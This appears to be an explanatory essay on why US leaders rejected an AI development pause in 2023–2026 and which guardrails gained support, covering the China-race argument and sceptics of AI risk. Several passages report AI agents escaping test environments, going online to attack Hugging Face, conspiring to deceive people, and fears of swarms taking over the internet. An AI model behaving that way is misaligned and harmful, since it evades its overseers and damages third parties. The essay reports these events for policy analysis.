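# Why political leaders reject a pause in AI development, and which guardrails have won support in the United States

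## What is meant by a pause and by a guardrail

A pause in AI development is a halt to building frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, either for a set period or until some condition is met. The few companies that train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called frontier developers. Scientists and campaigners have asked for a pause since 2023, and most political leaders in the United States have refused. Legislators have meanwhile proposed narrower rules, which people in Washington usually call guardrails. These limit how companies build, test, sell or use AI while development continues, and some have become law.

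Politicians use both words loosely. In December 2026 Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, presented her plan in her newsletter as a way "to put real guardrails on AI" (Slotkin (2026), *Now is the moment for action*). The plan includes an immediate pause on the most advanced models, according to Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*. Three months earlier, President Donald Trump told reporters "We can put guardrails, we can do this and that" while rejecting a slowdown, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Because Slotkin used "guardrails" for a plan that includes a pause and Trump used it while rejecting a slowdown, we need to define the word before asking which guardrails won support.

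### The terms, and a test for each

A policy counts as a **pause** if it stops training. The clearest example is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), in which the Future of Life Institute asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A pause can also have no fixed end date. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, propose halting advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set its rules. That pause could last years, depending on how fast Congress and the new agency worked.

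A **slowdown** is a deliberate reduction in speed without a full stop. Its supporters in the industry call it pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and a few lines later asks the industry to slow down. Pauses and slowdowns can overlap, since a law that made every company wait two months between training runs would impose a series of short pauses that together slowed development.

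A **ban on superintelligence** forbids only one kind of future system, AI that far exceeds human ability. Its scope depends on how superintelligence is defined. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Sanders and Casar use a much lower threshold, which includes any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some models of 2026 already meet this definition, in which case the ban would cover products people use today.

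A **guardrail** is a rule that a company could obey in full while still training its next model. For example, a requirement to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with offices, access badges and company laptops, is a guardrail because training continues while they watch. Guardrails can still slow development, and a demanding enough one becomes hard to distinguish from a slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) have significant costs and will make progress slower, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). A *targeted* guardrail is aimed at a named harm, use or group of developers, such as a rule about chatbots for children or a duty that falls only on the largest companies.

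**Framing** is the choice of which aspect of an issue to put first when arguing for or against a policy. For example, Slotkin and Sanders frame nearly the same measure differently. Slotkin defends a pause on advanced models as a matter of national security. Sanders, asking for much the same halt, told the Senate that AI threatens the economy and "many millions of jobs", as Gioino (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*. Replacing the word "pause" with "guardrail" differs from reframing because the policy usually changes too.

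**Preemption** means that federal law overrides state law. California has a law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September 2026 to speed up the law's implementation, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). If Congress barred states from enforcing such laws, California's would still exist but have no force.

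"Moratorium" has two opposite uses in American debate. It can mean a stop to AI development, as in the 2023 letter, which asked governments to "institute a moratorium" if the labs would not pause by themselves. House Speaker Mike Johnson used the word in this sense when he rejected "some sort of emergency moratorium" in September 2026 (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026), a repost of a Fox News report). It can also mean a federal bar on states enforcing their own AI laws, an idea that reached a Senate vote in 2025. Because one would restrain AI companies and the other would restrain the governments that regulate them, a politician can consistently back one and oppose the other. Below, "pause" means a stop to AI development and "state-law moratorium" means the federal bar.

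### The calls, from 2023 to 2026

The March 2023 letter came from the staff of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, after they consulted AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed it when Fortune (2023) reported on it. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

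The requested pause was narrower than its reputation suggests, because it would not have applied to existing products or most AI research. Critics said that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply above some threshold of computation. Labs and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit. The letter also asked for an AI regulator, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Most of these are guardrails, and the pause was meant to give time to develop them, though the institute conceded that the work would take longer than six months. No frontier developer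 acted on the request.

In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement that went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It set no end date, and the ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably", as well as strong public buy-in. The statement names nobody to judge when either condition is met. Its first signatories ranged from Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser (Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had organised an earlier statement on extinction risk, headed its newsletter item "Bipartisan Coalition for Superintelligence Moratorium" and reported over 50,000 signatories.

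Russell, who signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point, since a prohibition with conditions for lifting it resembles a safety standard that nobody can yet meet, but the distinction makes little difference to a company that wants to build the technology.

The next calls came from inside the industry. Stanciuc reports that in July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI labs signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to pace development. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay that made the argument a central political issue. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons why he came to support a slower pace. Since about that summer, AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. And in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging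 Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act in the world coherently enough for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He asked what anyone would have done with the extra time. By 2026, he thought researchers could learn a lot from studying the models, and that an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the risk.

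His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for rivals.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all. The easiest would ban narrow and plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out.

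Under the definitions above, step one is a guardrail, step two is a slowdown, and step three covers both. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting training. He does not specify how long a slowdown should last, but he says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that Chinese projects would pull ahead.

Several AI company leaders supported the essay on the day it was published, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). An hour after publication, Musk, whose company SpaceXAI builds frontier models, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at half past twelve. That evening Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said that the essay pointed towards the right path and that the details needed working through. Berkowitz describes Musk as a holdout from earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, which is hard to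 reconcile with his signing of the 2023 letter. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

The executives agreed, but Berkowitz remarks that they had yet to show they meant the same thing by "slow". The 2023 letter was mocked, but it did give a unit of measurement. A slowdown has to be measured against the speed at which AI would otherwise have advanced, which no outsider can observe. Amodei has since gone a little further. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that in December he said he would be open to a verifiable pause if it were "truly global" and included China, which he thought unlikely.

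Senators Sanders and Slotkin asked for more than the executives had. On 23 September, Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and impose a pause until the regulator is ready. Sanders pressed for it again in a Senate speech at the start of December. Within days, Slotkin called for a pause that would also cover new data centers and sales of powerful chips to China.

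### Who can act in the United States

The president can direct federal agencies, negotiate abroad and use the powers that existing statutes grant. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models. But that same month his administration took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market for a couple of weeks, relying on export-control law because no AI-specific safety statute exists (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Only the president can formally declare a national emergency, so Sanders's speech declaring one did not change the law. The White House also controls diplomacy, so Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues could only urge Trump to negotiate with Xi Jinping over frontier models (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*).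 Agencies such as the Commerce Department can do only what Congress has authorised. Nuala O'Connor, a specialist in technology governance, told Newsweek that it is uncertain whether any legal mechanism exists for an industry-wide federal pause.

A mandatory pause therefore probably needs a new statute, and federal statutes are hard to pass. A bill has to get out of committee, win a majority in the House, and in most cases get 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. The president can then veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Sanders's bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and will decide which bills come to a vote, but Trump, who rejects even a slowdown, can still veto them. States face fewer obstacles. They can regulate companies that do business within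 their borders, unless federal law preempts their rules, and they have done so while Congress has not.

### How to tell whether a framing mattered

If a guardrail passes where a pause has failed, the reason may be how its sponsors presented it or that it required less of everyone. Three kinds of evidence can help separate these explanations: the reasons leaders state, similar bills with different outcomes, and experiments.

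Leaders' stated reasons are the easiest evidence of their motives to collect, but the least reliable. According to Garekar, within a few days in September 2026 Trump said that the country that wins AI wins outright, called the warnings a hoax, and questioned why any industry would ask for rules that could bankrupt it. Any of these reasons, or none, might have decided the matter for him. Politicians also tend to give the reason they expect voters to accept, so their statements are decent evidence of which arguments they think will persuade, but much weaker evidence of why they acted.

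Pairs of similar bills come closer to testing the effect of framing, since the outcome is an actual vote or signature. But no two bills differ only in their framing. Sponsors change the text when they change the pitch, and companies that fought the first version may have won enough concessions to accept the second. Political incentives can also change between votes. Berkowitz describes legislators discovering, 51 days before the midterm elections, that they could gain politically by cracking down on AI. If a bill failed in the spring of 2026 and a near copy passed that autumn, even the same members would have faced different incentives. There are also few such pairs, so one unusual case can skew the results.

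Experiments avoid that problem by randomly assigning people to read different arguments for the same policy. Any difference in support between the groups then comes from the wording, apart from sampling error. But the participants are usually members of the public, who read a few sentences and give an answer that has no consequences for them. A legislator hears from lobbyists, donors and party leaders before voting, and opponents can rebut the argument. Even with careful randomisation, an experiment reveals little about framing if one group reads about a pause and another about guardrails, because those are different policies.

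## The argument that a pause would hand the lead to China

Many American politicians reject a pause because they expect China to carry on without one. Written out in full, their argument has four premises:

1. The United States and China are racing to build the most capable AI, and the winner will gain a lasting advantage.
2. China would not pause if the United States did.
3. A pause would therefore cost the United States its lead.
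4. Losing the lead would be worse than the risks of going on.

The conclusion follows only if all of these are true. Politicians often say only that a pause would give China the lead, and leave their listeners to infer the rest of the argument.

### Who has made the argument

Senators were already making this argument on 16 May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute's letter. At a hearing that day, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked the witnesses whether they would support a six-month pause. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat in the chair, then gave his own answer: "The world won't wait." According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he said that adversaries were moving ahead and that "a flat stop sign" would worry him very much. He did want safeguards, and had opened the hearing by proposing that companies test their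 systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, replied that the United States surely had to continue its research "to keep pace with our foreign rivals". It could still stop companies from releasing a system to 100 million people before an outside review. Because training would continue, this guardrail would do little to reduce any lead over China.

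That July, according to Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Amodei told the same subcommittee that pausing American development would only "hand over its power" to adversaries. In his 2026 essay, Amodei gives a different reason for having opposed a pause in 2023, which is that researchers could have learned little from the models of the time. The two reasons are compatible, but only the one he gave Congress concerns China.

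In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, applied the argument to regulation in general. He said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Democrats also accept that there is a race. Cantwell has said "we want to win against China", and Chuck Schumer warned in 2023, as Senate majority leader, that the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead". Abiri finds that the parties differ mainly over how policy should respond, with Republicans warning against overreach and Democrats arguing that well-designed guardrails can support American leadership.

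In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He worried that China might not pause too, and that Americans would then find themselves under the power of Chinese AI.

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's essay, Speaker Johnson said that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He also said that companies that want to slow down should do so. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if every leading American company slowed down by choice, the country would lose as much ground to China as it would under a law that slowed them all equally. Johnson's real objection may be to the government imposing a slowdown.

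Trump applied the argument to guardrails as well as to a slowdown. When Xi visited the White House that month, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report reposted by ChinaTechNews.

British and French leaders have also resisted strict rules, though they had no lead to protect. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said in October 2023 that his government would not rush to regulate a technology it did not yet fully understand, and he invited China to the AI safety summit he hosted the following week. Two months later President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. He feared falling further behind both the United States and China, which gives France a reason to hurry whether or not China pauses.

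### Whether there is a race, and what the winner would get

In an interview carried by PBS, Jake Sullivan, who was Joe Biden's national security adviser, described a scenario in which AI reaches recursive self-improvement. The first country to get there would be hard to catch and would have "an enduring advantage". Sullivan presented this as one of several possible scenarios, but said the heads of major American AI labs believe they are living in it.

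The scenario depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. If the speedup is large, the leading country's small lead grows into a large one. If the speedup is slight, a six-month lead remains six months.

Some scholars doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They also argue that China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They draw on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whose paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* concludes that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues add that some of these people are probably sincere and that others may be exaggerating the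 threat on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than legislators do and profit from policies that favour speed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said in *China's Not the Problem. We Are* (2026), an episode of Interesting Times with Ross Douthat, that it was hard to call it a race because the two countries want different things from AI.

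China is competing in AI. Abiri quotes Xi telling a Politburo study session in 2018 to take the high ground in core AI technologies, and telling another in April 2025 that AI is "a strategic technology". Xi called on officials to master high-end chips, but also warned of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges". These statements are weak evidence that he wants to reach superintelligence first, because a leader might say the same things if he wanted a strong industry that does not depend on American suppliers.

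But the evidence that he does not want it is also weak. Abiri points out that outsiders cannot see policy debates in Beijing and have to infer intentions from public statements and successive drafts of rules. A secret programme would leave much the same public record. Nor does the lobbying show that the claim is false, since companies can profit from a true claim.

The United States has not acted as if it were sure it is in a decisive race with China. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on AI chips and has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. AI chips are the main thing China lacks, so selling them makes little sense if a few months' lead will decide who dominates the century.

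Abiri rejects the assumption that a lead would last, which Abiri calls the durable lead assumption, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Those figures come from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which predates the summer of 2026, when by Amodei's account recursive self-improvement began. They therefore don't establish whether leads still shrink. China could also cut a lead short by stealing the best American models.

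If Abiri is right that leads disappear within months, a pause would give up little of lasting value. But the United States would also have little time to pause before losing its lead, so anyone who makes this argument cannot also claim that the country has plenty of time.

### How much of the lead a pause would cost

The size of the loss depends on three quantities. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the United States leads by L months and pauses for p months, while China goes on at a fraction r of its normal pace. The lead that remains at the end is

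L − r × p

If the United States has a six-month lead and pauses for six months while China keeps its normal pace (r = 1), the lead falls to 6 − 6 = 0 months. If China moves at half its normal pace (r = 0.5), the lead falls to 6 − 3 = 3 months. A two-year pause, which the bill by Sanders and Casar could easily produce, would leave the United States 18 months behind in the first case and 6 months behind in the second.

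The same arithmetic limits what a pause by one country can achieve. When r = 1, China matches the best American models after six months and then begins to surpass them. The pause therefore stops the world's most capable AI from improving for only six months, even if the United States extends it to two years. Amodei relies on this reasoning when he claims that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead.

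Nobody knows L or r precisely. The best Chinese models in late 2026 were some months behind the leading American ones, so L = 6 is not absurd. The gap in computing power looks far wider. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient.

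This estimate covers two sites rather than two countries. It is also weaker evidence about r than it may seem, because China's developers already work with too few chips and their current pace reflects that. The shortage helps explain why they are behind, but it gives no reason to expect them to slow down when the Americans stop.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, might give such a reason. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. In Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one US official said that Washington regards distillation as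 the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the official is right, Chinese companies could keep learning from existing American models during a pause until they caught up, but would then have nothing better to copy. In the formula, r would stay near 1 until the lead reached zero, and then r would fall. The US government's complaint about distillation therefore supports the fear that China would catch up, but weakens the fear that it would pull ahead.

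The formula leaves out recursive self-improvement, which makes the lead so valuable in Sullivan's scenario. It also assumes that American companies would be no better prepared after a pause than before it, but they might use the time for safety research, or to build data centers if the law allowed it. Slotkin's plan would not allow that construction, though its halt to chip sales to China might lower r.

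### Whether China would pause

Chinese officials have said they want international rules for AI, but neither statement below includes an offer to stop training models. Fortune (2025) reported that Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that Beijing wanted to help set the rules, while other Chinese officials attacked Western limits on access to AI. In May 2026 the foreign ministry said that Xi and Trump had agreed to hold talks between their governments on AI and that the two countries should work together to improve AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

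China's leaders might pause if they were confident that the United States had stopped, but politicians who say that China would not pause usually treat its decision as fixed. Two tables show why it matters whether China's decision depends on what the United States does. Their illustrative numbers rank the outcomes for each country from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the United States' number first.

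In the first table each country most wants to race while the other pauses.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by racing whether China pauses (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). China faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to pause would not be enough, because each side would gain by breaking it. An agreement can hold only if inspectors are likely to catch cheating and the penalty is large enough to make cheating worse than pausing.

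In the second table each country most wants both to pause.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States should still race if China races, but if China pauses, the United States now does better by pausing too (4, against 3 for racing). This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. If we treat the ranks as actual amounts, pausing has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance that China pauses is above one half. Each side would pause without being forced if it had enough evidence that the other had stopped.

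Pausing alone is the worst outcome for the United States in both tables, so Vance's worry is reasonable in either case. The tables differ on whether an agreement could work without heavy penalties, which depends on how valuable leaders think winning would be. The first table fits a president who believes that whoever wins AI wins everything and will be able to control what it has built, while the second fits one who thinks the winner might well lose control of its own AI and so has much less reason to want to win alone. The two governments may fit different tables, and each may be wrong about which one fits the other.

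Critics of race rhetoric worry that it could create the situation shown in the first table. Rendall and colleagues argue that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if American leaders keep announcing a race. Abiri describes a similar pattern in regulation, in which each country loosens its rules in response to the other. China's 2023 rules for generative AI kept strict controls on content but dropped a licensing requirement that had been in the draft, and some scholars attribute such leniency to competition with the West. American politicians then cite Chinese competition as a reason to keep their own rules light.

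### Whether losing the lead is worse than going on

Rendall and colleagues make the fullest case that racing is the greater danger. They argue that the United States might lose the race anyway, that the race might start a war, and that whoever builds superintelligence might lose control of it.

They argue that competition would push militaries to automate decisions, possibly including those about nuclear weapons, and would leave less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could easily disagree about who was ahead, and each could enter a confrontation expecting to win. A country that saw its rival's AI improving explosively might attack before it was too late. The paper acknowledges that this last step is weak, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either nuclear power bombing the other's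 data centers to stop what looks like harmless research. Still, the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan.

Rendall and colleagues also argue that a race makes losing control of AI more likely. Building very capable AI is quicker without regard for safety. Competitors who each want to be first will spend less time on safety, keep more secrets and cooperate less on research that would help them all. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who compare the situation to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought falling behind was unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control.

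Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race ahead in AI for the sake of safety. In his view, only a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it at the most dangerous stage to make time for safety research, and negotiate international rules from a position of strength.

Rendall and colleagues doubt the plan for three reasons. China might not wait while America built a decisive weapon. An American monopoly on superintelligence could guard against a dictator abroad, but it could also help one at home. And the plan works only if the government uses its lead to improve safety, which they think the Trump administration has shown little interest in doing. This last objection is hard to answer, because the lead gives no protection if nobody is ever willing to use it. Amodei's essay can be read as a proposal to start using it for safety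 now. Trump rejected the proposal partly to preserve the lead.

Defenders of the competition argument have a better reply than Aschenbrenner's. If AI that escapes human control would endanger everyone, it hardly matters which country builds it. An American pause that China ignored would remove the risk from American laboratories but not from Chinese ones, where it might arrive only a few months later. The United States would have given up its lead and still faced most of the danger. Much of what Rendall and colleagues say about loss of control therefore supports stopping both countries, but gives only limited support to stopping one. They make little use of it to argue for a unilateral pause. They recommend that the United States do safety research alone instead. It could then share the results with China, as it once shared with the Soviet Union a technology for preventing unauthorised use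 of nuclear weapons.

Abiri's case also gives less help to a pause than its tone suggests. He attacks what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country should drop safety rules now to win the race and tidy up later. Besides the assumption that leads last, he challenges two others:

- **That rules slow companies down a great deal.** Abiri replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation, where economists have generally found small effects on competitiveness.
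- **That speed without rules makes a country safer.** He argues that it leaves a country more exposed to cyberattacks and machine-made disinformation in the near term, to biological weapons after that, and eventually to AI that nobody can control.

A transparency rule or a testing requirement may well cost a company little, but a halt to training stops the work by definition, so evidence about the effects of good rules cannot settle the case for a pause. A senator could accept everything Abiri writes about regulation and still agree with Blumenthal about a pause. Cruz's version of the argument is easier to challenge, because he used China as a reason to avoid ordinary regulation, and a rule that does not slow American companies cannot hand China the lead.

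### Proposals that try to meet the argument

The obvious answer to the claim that China would not pause is a pause that includes China, the only kind Amodei has said he would be open to. The hard part would be verifying it. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute suggested limiting the computation used in a training run, which would give inspectors something to measure and at least point them towards large data centers. But Rendall and colleagues question whether governments would accept the monitoring this requires. They add that, in the long run, better algorithms are likely to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. The limit would then have to keep falling, and inspectors would have more and more places to check.

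Cantwell and her 16 colleagues asked for something less ambitious in September 2026. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, they urged Trump to negotiate with Xi on standards for developing and testing models, on monitoring them, and on keeping autonomous systems under human control. They also wanted "technological verification" of any agreement. They did not ask for a pause, but an agreement on guardrails still addresses the broader competition argument, because neither country falls behind through a rule that both follow.

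A few days before the summit between Trump and Xi, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two governments warn each other about serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks. By 26 September, both sides had agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026). The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

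On 10 November, before leaving for another meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the two countries to next exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that a week later the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

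None of this limits how fast either country develops AI, but it may help with the problem in the second payoff table, where each side would pause if it trusted the other to do so. Governments that share testing methods and report accidents learn something about each other's programmes and about whether the other side tells the truth, though they would learn much more from inspections.

Amodei's own plan, which does not require China's consent, is to use chip controls to slow Chinese development so that democracies can slow down too without falling behind. This would reduce r in the formula. If China were held to half its normal pace, the United States could run at half speed indefinitely and keep its lead, or stop completely for a year before losing a six-month lead.

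The chip controls in this plan take time to work and may wear off. Asia Times reported before the summit that Chinese commentators expected further American restrictions to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, in which case r would fall for a while and then recover. The plan could also make it harder to reach the agreements that Amodei wants with China later. If the United States slows China's industry in the name of safety, Chinese leaders may conclude that safety was never the real aim and be suspicious of any agreement. But China would have more reason to sign if it could not win by racing.

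## The argument that the risks are speculative

Leaders who make the competition argument weigh the loss of a lead against the dangers of continuing development. Leaders who doubt those dangers do not need to make that comparison. Some say the feared events will not happen. Others say they might, but that the evidence is too weak to justify a pause. A third group says talk of catastrophe draws effort away from addressing the harm AI already does.

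People often combine these claims. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made all three within about ten days in September 2026. He said there was "a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He said predictions of extinction within a few years were irresponsible and had no basis in science (CBS News, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings*), and he called such fears a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*).

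These claims support different policies. Someone who is certain that AI will never escape human control has no reason to support safeguards against it. Someone who finds the evidence thin has a reason to collect more through testing and monitoring. Someone who worries that the debate distracts from other problems may want strict rules on those problems instead.

### Trump, Huang and the claim that it will not happen

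The warnings Trump dismissed had built up over a few days. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that both companies were risking everyone's lives. His post drew about 170 million views, according to *黄仁勋在All-In峰会上反驳AI末日论* (2026) on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Amodei's essay followed on 12 September.

Trump answered the next day at his golf resort in Ireland. He told reporters that "negative forces," whom he did not identify, were making claims about things that won't happen, according to a paraphrase in MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On 14 September he wrote six posts about AI. In one, he called the idea of AI "destroying Humanity" a hoax (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026)). In another, he introduced himself as "the Hoax Buster" and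 called the fears "even wilder" than the Russia investigation or "the Global Warming Scam" (RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026)). He then phoned Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Trump told the audience that robots taking over the world was "not going to happen," Garekar reported.

The posts give no reason to think that AI systems will stay under control. Trump mostly tries to discredit the warnings by association, but his comparison to climate change is awkward because the scientific evidence for climate change is strong. Calling the warnings a "hoax" also makes his claim difficult to test, because anyone who believes they are a conspiracy can treat each new expert warning as a sign that the conspiracy is larger. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) traces a similar idea to David Sacks, a Trump adviser who has blamed the alarm on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

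Trump's other remarks that day fit badly with a flat denial. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. A hoax would need no guardrail, so in these posts he came closer to claiming that the risk is real but that he has it under control. John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, who had discussed AI with Trump in private, read him in much the same way. *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026) reports that Thune said Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails and disliked the "paranoia and noise". Thune was preparing his own AI bill, so he had a reason to describe the president as persuadable.

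Huxiu reports that Huang regards figures such as a 10% chance of extinction within ten years as invented, because nobody has a sound basis for calculating them. He points to earlier forecasts that failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. Ten years later there were more jobs for radiologists than ever, and the forecast had made a shortage worse by discouraging people from entering the field. Huxiu also cites the prediction that AI would write 90% of code, but this is now a poor example of a failed forecast because AI writes most of the code at the leading labs.

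The radiology case is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about AI, even from pioneers. It is an equally good reason to distrust Huang's own figure of zero for the chance of catastrophe, since nobody could know that figure is right if the chance can't be calculated.

Huang does accept that AI can cause accidents. He wants several independent bodies to inspect the labs with the most computing power, as auditors inspect company accounts. This plan resembles the first step of Amodei's, although the two men disagree completely about the risk of extinction. Hong (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* that by October Nvidia was working to prevent further breaches by AI agents.

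### What officials concluded from the 2026 incidents

Since the July 2026 incident that alarmed Amodei, sceptics can no longer say that AI agents acting together against their makers' wishes exist only in thought experiments. According to RTL Today, OpenAI disclosed that some of its experimental models had escaped their closed test environments, got online and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a site that stores code. The Associated Press report carried by ABC News described a series of hacks in which agents showed they could conspire to deceive people.

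Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, joined Amodei and Altman in calling for a slowdown. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, responded to the same summer's events by warning that foreign powers could use AI against China. In an article that RTL Today describes, he singled out the hacking abilities of American models. He was worried about AI under the control of other governments rather than the loss of control that Amodei fears.

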